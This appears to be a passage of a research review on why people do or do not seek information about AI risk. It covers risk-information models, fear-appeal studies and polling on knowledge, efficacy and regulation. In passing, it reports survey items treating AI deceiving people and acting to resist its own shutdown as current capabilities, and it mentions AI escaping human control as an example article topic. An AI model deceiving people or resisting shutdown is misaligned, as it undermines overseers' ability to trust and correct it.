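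Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, mostly agree about norms. Yang, Aloe and Feeley (2014), in *Risk Information Seeking and Processing Model: A Meta-Analysis*, found that a reduced model with only current knowledge and informational subjective norms (perceived social pressure to be informed) might predict seeking and careful processing about as well as the full model. In their data, current knowledge explained more of the variation in seeking than the threshold, which is how much knowledge people think they need.

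*Reduced Risk Information Seeking Model (RISK)* (2022) pooled 50 studies and restored the threshold, meaning how much people think they need to know, to the model. Norms had the strongest relationship with seeking, followed by the threshold and then current knowledge. Knowledge and the threshold were more weakly related to seeking when people didn't regard the risk as personally relevant. This could matter for AI, since people may worry about its effects on society without expecting to be harmed themselves. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Related to Health Information Seeking* (2022), which covers 89 studies and 62,957 people, found that norms and the perceived usefulness of the information were more strongly related to seeking than emotions and other beliefs were.

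*Disentangling the Effects of Cognitive, Affective, and Sociocultural Factors* (2024) combined 52 articles and found that avoiding information about a risk correlated most strongly with norms that favour avoiding it (.50), followed by feeling overloaded with information (.30). Information insufficiency had a correlation of −.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in avoidance. Worry was associated with very slightly less avoidance (−.08), but anxiety was associated with more (.26). A poll that asks only whether people are "concerned" about a risk can't distinguish worried people from anxious ones.

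The figures for norms may be too high, however. Surveys often measure norms by asking respondents whether people whose opinions they value would approve of their seeking information, and measure intention by asking whether they plan to seek it. The wording is so similar that some of the correlation could come from people answering both questions the same way. Someone who already plans to look something up may also assume that their friends would approve. Experiments that change what people believe about others' expectations would provide better evidence than more surveys.

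### Plans to search and actual searches

Many of these studies asked people whether they intended to seek information or remembered having done so. *Information Seeking Behaviors and Intentions in Response to Environmental Health Risk Messages* reports an experiment that observed a choice. In 2018, researchers recruited 1,823 American adults from an online panel and randomly assigned each person to one of three hazards: arsenic, the plastics chemical bisphenol A, or gases from household products. Some people read an alarming message about the hazard, some a mild one, and some none. Everyone then answered questions about the factors in the reduced RISP model and decided whether to see more information.

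Just over half (54%) said yes and went to a page of links. Among those who declined, 46% said they had no time, 23% said they already knew about the risk, and 17% said they weren't concerned about it. Lack of concern was a fairly uncommon stated reason for not looking.

The model explained 41% of the variation in people's intention to seek information later, but only 15% in their choice to seek it on the spot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked about intentions last and used the earlier choice to help predict them. Still, people often don't do what they intend, so studies that measure only intentions probably overstate how well the models explain actual information seeking.

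Even the 54% may overstate how many people would search in ordinary life. The participants were earning rewards for completing a survey, and the information was one click away. Saying yes was also the only measure of seeking, because the researchers couldn't match the browsing records to individual participants. Adding a line that urged people to seek more information didn't change how many did.

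### Which comes first?

Most surveys ask about feelings and searches at the same time, so the searching could have come before the feelings. Dana might read about fish, mention it at dinner and only then discover that her sister is interested. Reading could also raise her sufficiency threshold by showing her the subject is more complicated than she thought. The Great Lakes researchers surveyed the same people in successive years, but Dunwoody and Griffin analysed each year separately and say their comparison doesn't show the direction of influence.

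Experiments partly answer this objection. In the 2018 experiment, alarming messages led people to rate the hazard as greater than they did after mild messages. People who gave higher ratings had stronger negative feelings, and people with stronger negative feelings were more likely to seek information. But the researchers randomly assigned only the messages, so the links between ratings, feelings and information seeking are still correlations. Both kinds of message also made people feel that they knew more, and people who felt this way were more likely to seek information, so a message doesn't have to make people feel ignorant to get them to look.

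Hwang and Jeong (2016), in *Information Insufficiency and Information Seeking*, tested this more directly by trying to change both halves of the felt gap. They varied how socially distant the risk from radon, a radioactive gas, seemed in order to shift the sufficiency threshold, and they varied what people learned about ways of coping with it in order to shift current knowledge. According to the paper on the 2018 experiment, theirs is among the studies that found no relationship between perceived knowledge and seeking. That is some reason to doubt that the positive link in the surveys is causal, since interest in a subject may lead people both to know more and to read more about it.

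### When feeling uninformed predicts little

The COVID-19 pandemic should have been a good test for RISP, since people were worried about a new disease and had a lot to learn. But the results gave little support to the idea that insufficiency, the gap between what people know and what they feel they need to know, leads them to look for information. In *Information Seeking and Processing during the Outbreak of COVID-19 in Taiwan*, insufficiency accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in seeking, the least of five groups of factors. In *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance?*, Zhao and Liu (2021) surveyed 1,946 people in mainland China in late February 2020 and found that those with larger gaps looked for less information.

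The Chinese result may be due largely to how the gap was measured. Zhao and Liu subtracted each respondent's knowledge rating from their threshold rating. The average gap was −5.91, so respondents on average claimed to know more than they needed to. In Dunwoody and Griffin's surveys, knowledge and threshold both predicted more seeking. If that holds here and the two ratings vary by similar amounts, a larger gap will predict less seeking whenever knowledge has the larger coefficient, even though a higher threshold predicts more. The sample was also unusual, since 69% of respondents had a degree and 90% were 40 or under.

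The Taiwanese researchers offer a different defence, borrowed from Yang and colleagues. People can judge how much they need to know about a familiar risk, but they have little idea what there is to know about a new one, so their threshold rating is close to a guess. The survey by Lu and colleagues fits this explanation. It asked 2,091 American adults about the flu vaccine, a familiar subject for most people, and insufficiency strongly predicted the intention to seek information in both vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

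Another COVID-19 study, which the Taiwanese researchers cite, asked people directly about their information needs, and their answers predicted information seeking well. A direct question may be a better measure for new risks, but the prediction is less impressive because people who say they need more information are close to saying they will look for it. If the 0–100 ratings work only for familiar risks, they are least useful for new ones, which the public has the most to learn about.

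A gap in knowledge may also matter only when people see some danger in it. In *The interplay between knowledge gap and perceived risk*, Shakeri, Evangelopoulos and Zavalina gave each of 289 people one of eight risk scenarios and compared two explanations of their motivation to seek information. In the explanation that fitted better, the effect of a knowledge gap depended on how risky the situation seemed, and the gap had no significant effect on its own. That would help explain the weak averages, since most people are content to know almost nothing about many things. The study was fairly small and measured motivation rather than actual searches, so the idea needs a larger test.

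### Better questions about channels

Beliefs about channels predicted information seeking poorly in the early surveys, but the questions were crude. Dunwoody and Griffin had asked people for general views of the mass media, such as whether the media distort reality. Someone could think that journalists exaggerate and still expect a clear answer from her doctor. The model's developers therefore called for questions about what people expect to get from particular channels and how much they value it, an approach psychologists call expectancy-value.

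In *Understanding the Moderating Effects of Relevant Channel Beliefs and Information Gathering Capacity* (2026), Fung, Leung and colleagues, including RISP co-creator Griffin, tried this with 2,251 adults in Hong Kong. The new measure showed promise. Among people who felt able to gather information, those with favourable beliefs about personal channels (talking one-to-one or in small groups) were more likely to search actively.

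Some of the other results were the opposite of what RISP predicts. As people felt a larger gap in their knowledge, those with less confidence in their ability to gather information searched more, and processed what they found more carefully, than those with more confidence. One possible reason, which Dunwoody and Griffin gave for the Great Lakes results, is that people who think they could easily find something out may not bother. If so, giving worried people better search skills would not necessarily get them to search.

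## Do people feel that they know too little about AI, and do they look for more?

About half of Americans say they know only some or hardly anything about AI, and nearly three-quarters think it is important for people to understand it. Models of risk information seeking predict that worried people who know little about a subject they consider important will look for more information, but there is little sign of this with AI. Web searches for AI's gravest risk have stayed rare, and when researchers tested one of the models on AI, people with stronger negative feelings felt less short of information than others did.

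### Worry and curiosity

Few researchers have asked people about AI using the models' own questions. Ai, Li and colleagues (2025) did so in *Extending the planned risk information seeking model (PRISM)*, using the model that treats looking something up as a planned act. To find out whether some kinds of people are keener than others to learn about AI, they also measured innovativeness, which is roughly a readiness to try new information technology, and two kinds of curiosity. Interest-type curiosity is the pleasure of finding out something new, and deprivation-type curiosity is the discomfort of not knowing something.

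| Trait or feeling | Felt gap in knowledge (information insufficiency) | Intention to seek information about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | Lower | No significant link |
| Interest-type curiosity | Higher | Higher |
| Deprivation-type curiosity | No significant link | No significant link |
| Innovativeness | Lower | Higher |

Apart from these individual differences, most of the results agreed with the model, but those on emotion did not. The model predicts that negative feelings will make people feel a larger gap in their knowledge and plan to look for more information. In this study, negative feelings were associated with a smaller perceived gap, and they did not predict whether people planned to look for more information.

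The result for deprivation-type curiosity also fits the theory poorly. Information insufficiency is supposed to work through much the same discomfort at not knowing, since people search until they feel confident enough to stop. Yet people prone to that discomfort were not significantly more likely to plan to read about AI. People who enjoy finding things out were more likely to, as were people who like new technology, even though the technology enthusiasts felt a smaller gap in their knowledge than others did. This evidence suggests that interest does more than fear to get people to read about AI.

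However, Ai and colleagues studied information about AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with danger. Someone who plans to read about the newest image generator counts as an information seeker. Curiosity and a liking for gadgets would predict that kind of reading, but fear wouldn't. A study that asked only about AI's risks might come out differently. The results are also correlations with what people intend to do, and a statistically significant correlation can still be weak.

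Research on other hazards mostly finds the opposite. *From fear to facts*, a study of outbreaks of flu-like illness, notes that in earlier tests of the RISP model, people who were more worried and anxious also felt a larger gap in their knowledge.

AI might differ because many people who dislike it have already made up their minds. Someone who thinks AI is a way for rich companies to sack people may feel she knows enough about it. Alternatively, reading a lot about AI's dangers could make people feel both worse about AI and better informed. That would produce the same negative link even if worry discouraged no one from seeking information.

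The distance of the risk may not explain why the model's predictions about emotion failed for AI, even though most people don't expect AI to harm them personally this year. Link applied an adapted version of the same model to another distant risk, antibiotic resistance, which could kill millions of people a year by 2050, and the results of a survey of 1,584 German adults supported it. This isn't conclusive, because the model also performed fairly well overall on AI despite failing on emotion.

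One study can't show that worry never leads people to read about AI, but it does make a campaign that relies on worry look risky. The feeling of knowing too little was also a poor predictor of information seeking during the COVID-19 pandemic. Social pressure to be informed has been a better predictor, but someone whose friends never mention AI's risks probably feels very little of it.

### Asking AI is not the same as asking about AI

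A larger group of studies looks at why people use AI to find information. These studies often use the same models and similar vocabulary, so readers could easily mistake them for evidence about AI risk.

In *AI at everyone's fingertips*, Link and Beckmann surveyed 1,121 members of a German online panel about whether they planned to use AI chatbots to look for health information. Respondents were 52 years old on average, and 58% had at least a bachelor's degree. The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with planning to use AI, with the others held constant.

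| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Thinking that AI is a good way to find information | .42 |
| Feeling able to use AI for this | .21 |
| Thinking that people close to you use it or approve | .16 |
| Trusting AI | .07 |
| Judging it risky to use AI for this | .00 |
| Feeling worried, scared or uncertain about using AI for this | −.16 |

Together, these factors accounted for 55% of the variation in people's plans. Worry about the tool made people less likely to plan a search. Someone who fears that a chatbot will give her bad advice about her heart has a good reason not to ask it, and she may go to her doctor or a library instead. Link and Beckmann's result therefore doesn't show whether worried people want to know more about the risks of AI, so it doesn't support the result of Ai and colleagues, although the two look similar.

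The same goes for research such as Zhang (2026), which treats generative AI as an intermediary through which people get information. The two subjects do overlap when people ask a chatbot whether AI is dangerous. Those questions never reach a search engine, which makes information seeking about AI harder to observe.

### What people say they know

Without good data on the gap people feel between what they know about AI and what they need to know, researchers can use polls as a rough substitute. Some pollsters ask people how much they know or have heard about AI, which is a little like the models' rating of current knowledge. Others ask how important it is to understand AI, which is a little like the rating of how much knowledge people need.

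In April 2025, Quinnipiac University polled 1,562 adults on how much they felt they knew about AI. In response, 12% said a great deal, 35% a good amount, 34% just some and 17% hardly anything. Two-thirds of Generation Z adults chose one of the top two answers, compared with a third of baby boomers.

Those answers partly reflect how much people use AI. Of those who said they knew hardly anything, 61% had never used AI tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those who said they knew a great deal. A student who writes her essays with a chatbot may truthfully say she knows a lot about AI without knowing that anyone worries about losing control of it.

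The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, addresses risk more directly, with separate questions about recent developments in AI and the concerns they raise. Asked about the concerns, 28% said they had read or heard a lot, 37% some, 24% a little and 11% nothing. The figures for developments were almost the same, at 30%, 39%, 22% and 9%. So most people who have heard of AI's progress have probably also heard that it worries some people. The 28% may be too high, however, because respondents had just read a page describing the concerns, and people can easily mistake something they have just read for something they had heard before.

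A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 found that 73% thought it extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is, and another 20% thought it somewhat important (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

Subtracting one set of answers from the other would not give information insufficiency, because the models compare two ratings by the same person, on the same scale, about the same risk. The polls had different respondents and used words instead of numbers. More importantly, the Pew question is about people in general. Someone can think that schools should teach children about AI without feeling any need to study it. And understanding what AI is doesn't necessarily include understanding what could go wrong with it.

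Kennedy and colleagues asked one pair of questions that comes closer. 76% said it was extremely or very important for them to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or a person. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence. The same people rated both the importance of this ability and their confidence in it, and for most of them confidence fell short. But spotting fakes is a skill that reading about AI may not improve much, so people could feel this gap strongly and still have no reason to look anything up.

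The polls are more useful for comparing groups. The next table uses Pew's figures.

| Group | Heard or read a lot about AI | Think it extremely or very important for people to understand AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 62% | 75% |
| Aged 65 and over | 32% | 72% |
| Postgraduate degree | 60% | 86% |
| High school or less | 38% | 63% |

Older Americans value an understanding of AI about as much as younger ones do, but only half as many have heard a lot about it. They have also fallen further behind, with the share who had heard a lot rising between 2022 and 2025 by 13 points among adults 65 and over and by 29 points among those under 30. Older people should have been catching up if valuing this knowledge but lacking it drove people to learn, so the people who know least don't seem to be trying hardest to find out more. The comparison is only suggestive, because much of what young people hear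 about AI probably reaches them through school, work and social media without any effort on their part.

The people who have heard the most about AI are the most likely to think it is important to understand it. Learning about AI may show people how much more there is to know, or those who have heard the most may be more educated and value understanding things in general. Either would help explain why, in the older surveys on polluted lakes and rivers, people who thought they knew more also looked for more information.

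### What people look up

Searches are better evidence than answers to pollsters because people don't search to impress an interviewer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at search trends for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a public statement on AI risk and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England put the danger in the news. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers ran stories about suicides linked to AI.

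"Near zero" may be misleading. Tools that track searches usually show each week as a percentage of the busiest week, so one large spike makes every other week look tiny even if many people were searching. Worried people may also search for other phrases, such as "is AI dangerous", or ask a chatbot. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigns to focus on everyday harms, so the contrast between extinction and suicide suits their argument. They also wrote before the September 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have changed what people search for.

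The change over time is harder to dismiss, because scaling doesn't affect comparisons between weeks. The pause letter was about regulating AI and got a lot of coverage, but far more people searched for "AI regulation" after reading about deaths. The number who felt uninformed about AI regulation can't have changed much in a week. The news had changed, and people now had something particular to wonder about.

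People make an effort to learn about AI when they expect to gain from it. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 39% of employed adults said they were learning new skills so they could use AI to be more productive at work. The figure was 55% among those with a four-year degree and 27% among those without one. This kind of learning is far more common than searching for information about extinction, but it's about using AI rather than about its dangers.

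Americans rely mainly on social media, traditional news media and science communicators for news about AI, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published this autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. Algorithms choose much of what people see on social media, so heavy exposure to posts about AI is poor evidence that people are worried enough to look into it.

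People most trust university researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, but neither is among the main places where they get their information. One in five trust nobody. That share rises to 30% among people who are very concerned about AI's long-term impact, the group that the models predict will search for information. It is also higher among people who have never used AI (35%) and those who say they know nothing about it (31%).

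Distrust of this sort could explain why some worried people don't read about AI, but not most of them. Seven in ten very concerned people trust somebody, and in the older surveys, beliefs about the media hardly predicted whether people looked for information.

### Does knowing more make people want regulation?

Campaigners often hope that informed people will demand rules for AI. Bryson Gillette's survey provides some evidence for this. It tested people's knowledge of AI as well as asking them about it. Respondents judged whether AI could already do things such as recommend films, run a successful company or deceive people. There were 16 answers in total, and 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer.

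The survey then described "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far surpass them. The middle column below shows the share who thought companies should never develop expert-level AI, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe.

| Test score | Wary of developing expert-level AI | Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI |
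|---|---|---|
| High | 71% | 79% |
| Moderate | 58% | 65% |
| Low | 45% | 48% |

The differences are large, but the test may partly measure worry. Its questions included whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who answers yes has more reason to be wary. Fewer than half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can resist being shut down. High scorers were also older and more likely to have degrees. To show whether the knowledge itself makes people want regulation, researchers would need an experiment in which some people learn these facts and others don't.

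People who only claim to know a lot have different views. Among those who called their own knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of people with low test scores. Many in the first group work in technology or use AI every day, so they may have more to gain from it. Yet they most often supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. Some of them must have supported both approaches, which suggests that they were agreeing with whatever the survey proposed.

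People's ratings of their own AI knowledge only weakly match their test scores. About 35% of high scorers said they had a working knowledge of AI, compared with 31% of moderate scorers and 24% of low scorers. Someone who knows very little but feels well informed has no reason to look for more information, while someone who knows a good deal may still feel ignorant.

In the survey, the 56% of adults who were wary of expert-level AI were more likely than others to say they don't look for information about AI. More than half of them said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding, and 30% had never used an AI tool. These results are compatible with the finding that high scorers are the wariest, because the wary majority is large enough to include both people who know a lot about AI and people who want nothing to do with it.

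### Avoiding the subject, or knowing enough?

Perhaps worried people avoid the subject on purpose. Information avoidance means choosing not to learn something that is available and may be relevant. According to the review *Information Avoidance* (Sweeny, Melnyk and colleagues, 2010), people do this because the information might force them to give up a belief, oblige them to do something they would rather not do, or make them feel bad. A later review with the same title (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which people actively avoid information only if they know it is available and would turn it down even if it were free.

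All of these motives could apply to AI. An illustrator who uses an image generator every day might not want to read about what it is doing to her trade, because she would feel worse and might think she ought to stop using it. But people count as avoiding information only if they know it exists, which excludes much of the public. Someone who has never heard that an AI system might resist being shut down isn't avoiding the details. About a third of Americans had heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI.

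People who avoid the news because it depresses them will miss stories about AI along with stories about wars, without deciding to avoid AI in particular. News avoidance could help explain why some people have heard so little about AI, but not why people who do follow the news rarely look up more about it.

Ai and colleagues found that people with stronger negative feelings about AI wanted less information, but not that they planned to look for less. If fear made people turn away from AI, both should be true. Two groups could be cancelling each other out in the overall figure, one that reads more when upset and one that reads less. Research on other risks gives this some support, since it found opposite results for worry and anxiety.

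Wary Americans' reluctance to look for information about AI could reflect avoidance, but it could equally reflect a lack of interest. They are older than average and use AI less. People who avoid using AI may still be happy to read an article about its dangers.

People may not look for more information about AI because they feel they know enough, even if they know little. A delivery driver who rates his knowledge at 20 out of 100, and thinks that is plenty for someone in his job, won't feel that he knows too little.

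Nearly half of Americans say they know a great deal or a good amount about AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 36% thought what they had heard about AI described its importance about right, 21% thought it exaggerated AI's importance, and 36% thought it understated it. The majority in the first two groups have little reason to look for more information. People may also have a fair idea of the risks already. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 960 American participants named a wide range of risks when researchers described particular uses of AI to them, although earlier research had suggested that people were aware of only a few.

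Other answers seem to contradict this. Most people worry about AI, yet when Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading its development represented their interests, 54% said they didn't know enough to say. But people can admit they know little about something without wanting to do anything about it. Most couldn't say who runs their water company, for example, and don't mind unless there is a problem with the water.

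Most of the public seems more likely to feel little need for information about AI than to be deliberately avoiding it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people with low test scores were less likely than others to have thought about AI's long-term effects, but 70% of them were still concerned about those effects. They sound more like people who agreed that the subject was worrying when a pollster brought it up than people struggling to keep it out of their minds. Avoidance is more plausible for the smaller number who know the arguments and find them upsetting.

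Researchers could try to separate the two by offering people a free page about AI's risks and asking those who decline why, much as in the 2018 experiment on household chemicals and other hazards. But some people who are avoiding the subject would say they already knew about it, because that is easier than admitting they'd rather not know. Asking everyone a few factual questions first would help distinguish them from people who do know about it.

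## Do people believe that anything they do would make a difference?

Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but sees nothing she can do about it has little reason to read more or to write to a politician. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives. We know much less from polls about whether people think a letter, a petition or a vote would change what AI companies build or what governments allow.

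People who believe that action is pointless could become frightened and, with no way to relieve the fear, avoid the subject, or they could calmly decide to spend their time on something else. Psychologists have mostly studied the fear, and economists the calm decision.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model (EPPM) to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and fail with others. Experiments had given little support to some earlier theorists' view that moderate fear worked best and that too much made people shut down. In 1970 Howard Leventhal had suggested that people respond to a scare in two separate ways, by dealing with the danger and by managing their own fear, but he couldn't say what makes them do one or the other. Witte argued that it depends on efficacy, meaning people's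 beliefs about whether they can act and whether acting would work.

*Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) describes two judgements that people make in order. Suppose a man reads in an article that criminals can copy his daughter's voice and phone him for money. He first judges how likely this is to happen to him (susceptibility) and how bad it would be (severity). If it seems unlikely or trivial, he stops reading. Otherwise he becomes frightened, and the fear makes him consider the article's advice to agree on a family password. If he thinks he can easily do that (self-efficacy) and that it would expose a fake caller (response efficacy), he sets a password, a response Witte calls danger control.

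Now suppose the article is about AI systems escaping human control, and it recommends writing to his senator. He knows how to write a letter, but he doubts that it would make AI any safer. According to the model, he is still frightened, so he turns to fear control, which means trying to feel less afraid without reducing the danger. He might decide that the danger is hype (denial), that the subject is too upsetting to think about (defensive avoidance), or that somebody is trying to manipulate him (reactance).

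If an article offers no advice, readers rely on their own experience and beliefs to judge whether anything can be done. Few people have tried to influence AI policy, so most have little experience of it working.

The model adds the two parts of threat together, adds the two parts of efficacy together, and multiplies the two sums. If someone's sense of efficacy is near zero, frightening them more should therefore produce hardly any extra protective action. Many public health workers also expect a boomerang effect, in which people who are frightened but offered no solution behave worse than if they had never seen the message.

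### Do frightening messages backfire?

Researchers have tested these predictions in well over a hundred experiments, mostly on health. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that stronger fear messages were more persuasive than weaker ones, with small correlations of .14 for attitudes, .11 for intentions and .15 for behaviour. Stronger messages also produced more defensive reactions (.20), and people who reacted defensively were less likely to follow the advice. Messages that did less to convince people they could protect themselves led to somewhat more defensiveness. These results all fit the EPPM.

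The results fit the model less well on how threat and efficacy combine. According to the model, frightening people without giving them a workable response should achieve little. Yet low-efficacy messages persuaded people more when the threat was high than when it was low. Threat and efficacy each increased persuasion, but the analysis found no significant evidence that either strengthened the other's effect. Allen and Witte note that this test drew on few studies, so it could have missed a real interaction.

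*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested whether fear messages backfire, using a larger set of 248 samples with 27,372 people. Compared with milder messages or none, fear messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of *d* = 0.29. The table shows how the effect varied with the content of the messages.

| Fear messages that | Average effect (*d*) |
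|---|---|
| Included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 |
| Included no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommended a one-off action | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 |
| Stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 |
| Stressed severity alone | 0.23 |

Fear messages with no efficacy statement worked about half as well as those with one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear messages did harm on average, so they rejected the strong version of the efficacy hypothesis, that fear messages without a solution backfire, and kept the weak version, that such messages are less effective.

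This is good evidence against a general boomerang effect, but it doesn't settle what happens with AI. Most of the experiments were on topics like smoking, where people already know what would protect them, so they don't really have low efficacy even when the message leaves it out. With AI, people may have no idea what would help. The comparisons are also between different studies, so messages with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in other ways.

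*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) comes closer to the AI case because it separates messages that left out efficacy from messages that cast doubt on it. For example, some experimenters told women that breast self-examination was hard to do and not very good at finding cancer. Across eight comparisons in which messages undermined both people's confidence that they could act and their belief that acting would work, the estimate pointed towards a backfire but was far from statistically significant. Few researchers run such experiments, partly because many consider it unethical to persuade people that they can't protect themselves. It therefore remains possible that fear appeals backfire among people who feel truly helpless.

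The main result, from 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, was that fear messages had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they explained that the recommended action works (response efficacy). Telling people that they were capable of it (self-efficacy) made no significant difference. If that carries over to politics, convincing people that senators take notice of letters will prompt more action than teaching them how to write one. However, the two kinds of efficacy are hard to separate in this literature, because only one of the experiments that deliberately varied efficacy varied them independently.

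The results by topic are less encouraging for using fear to get people to act on AI. Four-fifths of the messages were about health, where people can often reduce their own risk by acting alone. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment, where one person's conduct hardly changes the outcome. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but they counted changes in attitude as well as intentions and behaviour. Perhaps frightening messages about shared problems change what people think more than what they do. Both estimates come from only about a dozen samples, so this explanation is a guess.

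The evidence that fear messages change behaviour is weak. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear messages generally improved attitudes and intentions and got people to look for information and tell others. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and the fear message made no difference in that study. An earlier and stricter meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), which looked only at behaviour, found no significant overall effect across eight comparisons. In their data, fear had a larger effect when both kinds of efficacy were high, as Witte would predict.

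It is hard to tell how many people worried about AI are controlling their fear. Denial should show up in polls as low concern, but concern is high, and avoidance is hard to distinguish from a lack of interest. In EPPM terms, many people may also never get past the first judgement. They may agree that AI could be catastrophic (severity) but not feel that a catastrophe will happen to them (susceptibility), so they aren't frightened enough to ask what they could do.

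### What people say about control, voice and trust

A letter about AI can reduce the risk only if someone manages to write it, a politician takes notice, the government acts, and the new rules work. A person who doubts any one of these steps has low response efficacy, even if she is confident about the others. Most polls ask about one step at a time.

Pew's question on personal control measures something like people's confidence that they can avoid AI, rather than their confidence that they can influence AI policy. Only 13% of Americans thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 30% thought they had some. The share who wanted more control over how it was used rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. A woman whose bank uses AI to assess her loan application may rightly say that she has no control over it, yet believe that a law could give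 her some. Someone else who avoids every chatbot may feel fully in control but think politics is hopeless.

People can also want a say in AI without believing they have one. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. A new organisation commissioned the poll, and its founder, Alex Bores, had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry targeted him. Few people would choose billionaires over the public when the question is worded that way, so the result mainly shows who people think should be in charge.

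Confidence in government is closer to response efficacy, because most political action on AI amounts to asking a government to do something. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a December 2025 survey of 2,774 British adults, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who didn't trust it at all. Several focus group members thought the AI industry had too much influence over the politicians supposed to regulate it.

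In an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI. Few see either party as better on the issue, which may lead many to doubt that their vote would help.

British people seem to think that government rules on AI would help. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. More than 75% thought it very important that the government or independent regulators have a set of safety powers, rather than leaving control to private companies. People would have little reason to want such powers if they thought no one could control AI.

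| Finding | What it reveals about efficacy |
|---|---|
| 57% of Americans feel little or no control over AI in their lives (Kennedy and colleagues) | Whether people feel able to avoid AI themselves |
| US voters want the public to decide AI's future (Gold) | Nothing directly, since it is about who should decide |
| Few Americans see either party as better on AI (Fortune) | Whether voting for a different party would help |
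| 80% of UK adults distrust the government's ability to control AI (*UK Compass*) | Whether asking the government to act would help |
| 72% of UK residents say laws would make them more comfortable with AI (Ada Lovelace Institute) | Whether rules would help once they existed |

None of these questions covers self-efficacy for political acts, collective efficacy, or whether people think politicians would take notice of a letter about AI. Political scientists have asked about politics in general for decades, using statements such as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does". A pollster could easily add "about AI" to the end of that statement.

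Evidence that people think AI's course is inevitable comes mostly from interviews. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, expects to see self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said, and added that AI was going to evolve. He could have meant that nobody can stop AI, that governments could but won't, or only that he himself can't. The difference matters because evidence that politicians respond to letters might change the mind of someone who doubts his own influence, but not of someone who thinks AI would advance whatever politicians did.

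Participants in the British focus groups made similar remarks. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Stephen, a retired man in the West Midlands, thought that ordinary people had power collectively but that a rich minority kept them divided. He seems to doubt that they will ever unite.

Distrust doesn't always discourage people. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of the groups, argued that only governments can make rules, so the public has to demand that they become capable of it. She said that giving up on rules because government had failed would be surrender. In the survey, people who favoured regulation were more likely to vote and to be politically active than those who didn't. Voters who were leaving the governing Labour Party were more concerned about AI than those who stayed. Those who still trusted the state to act tended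 to move to the Greens, while those who didn't tended to move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. AI was hardly their main reason for switching, but distrust seems to have influenced their choice of party more than whether they supported one at all.

### The case for doing nothing

A person can also decide calmly that political action isn't worth her time. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that citizens often have good reason to stay uninformed about politics, which economists call rational ignorance. Learning which candidate has the better policy takes effort, and a single vote almost never decides an election, so the knowledge almost never changes what the voter gets.

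Downs's argument applies much more to information about AI policy than to other information about AI. Learning how voice-cloning scams work can help someone protect her savings, whatever everyone else does, and learning to use AI at work may raise her pay. But if she spends ten hours comparing two AI bills, she gains nothing unless she affects which one passes. This fits what Americans do, since about four in ten employed adults say they are learning AI skills for work, while web searches for AI extinction remain rare. The argument has less force for people who enjoy the subject, because reading about it is little burden to them. That may be one reason curiosity predicts plans to read about AI better than negative feelings do.

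Mancur Olson, another economist, made a similar argument about action in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins safer AI, everyone benefits, including people who did nothing. Each person is therefore better off letting others do the work, which is called free riding. If enough people reason this way, the campaign fails even though they all wanted it to succeed. Olson thought large groups overcome free riding only by compelling people to contribute or by offering members something outsiders can't have, such as a professional journal or cheap insurance.

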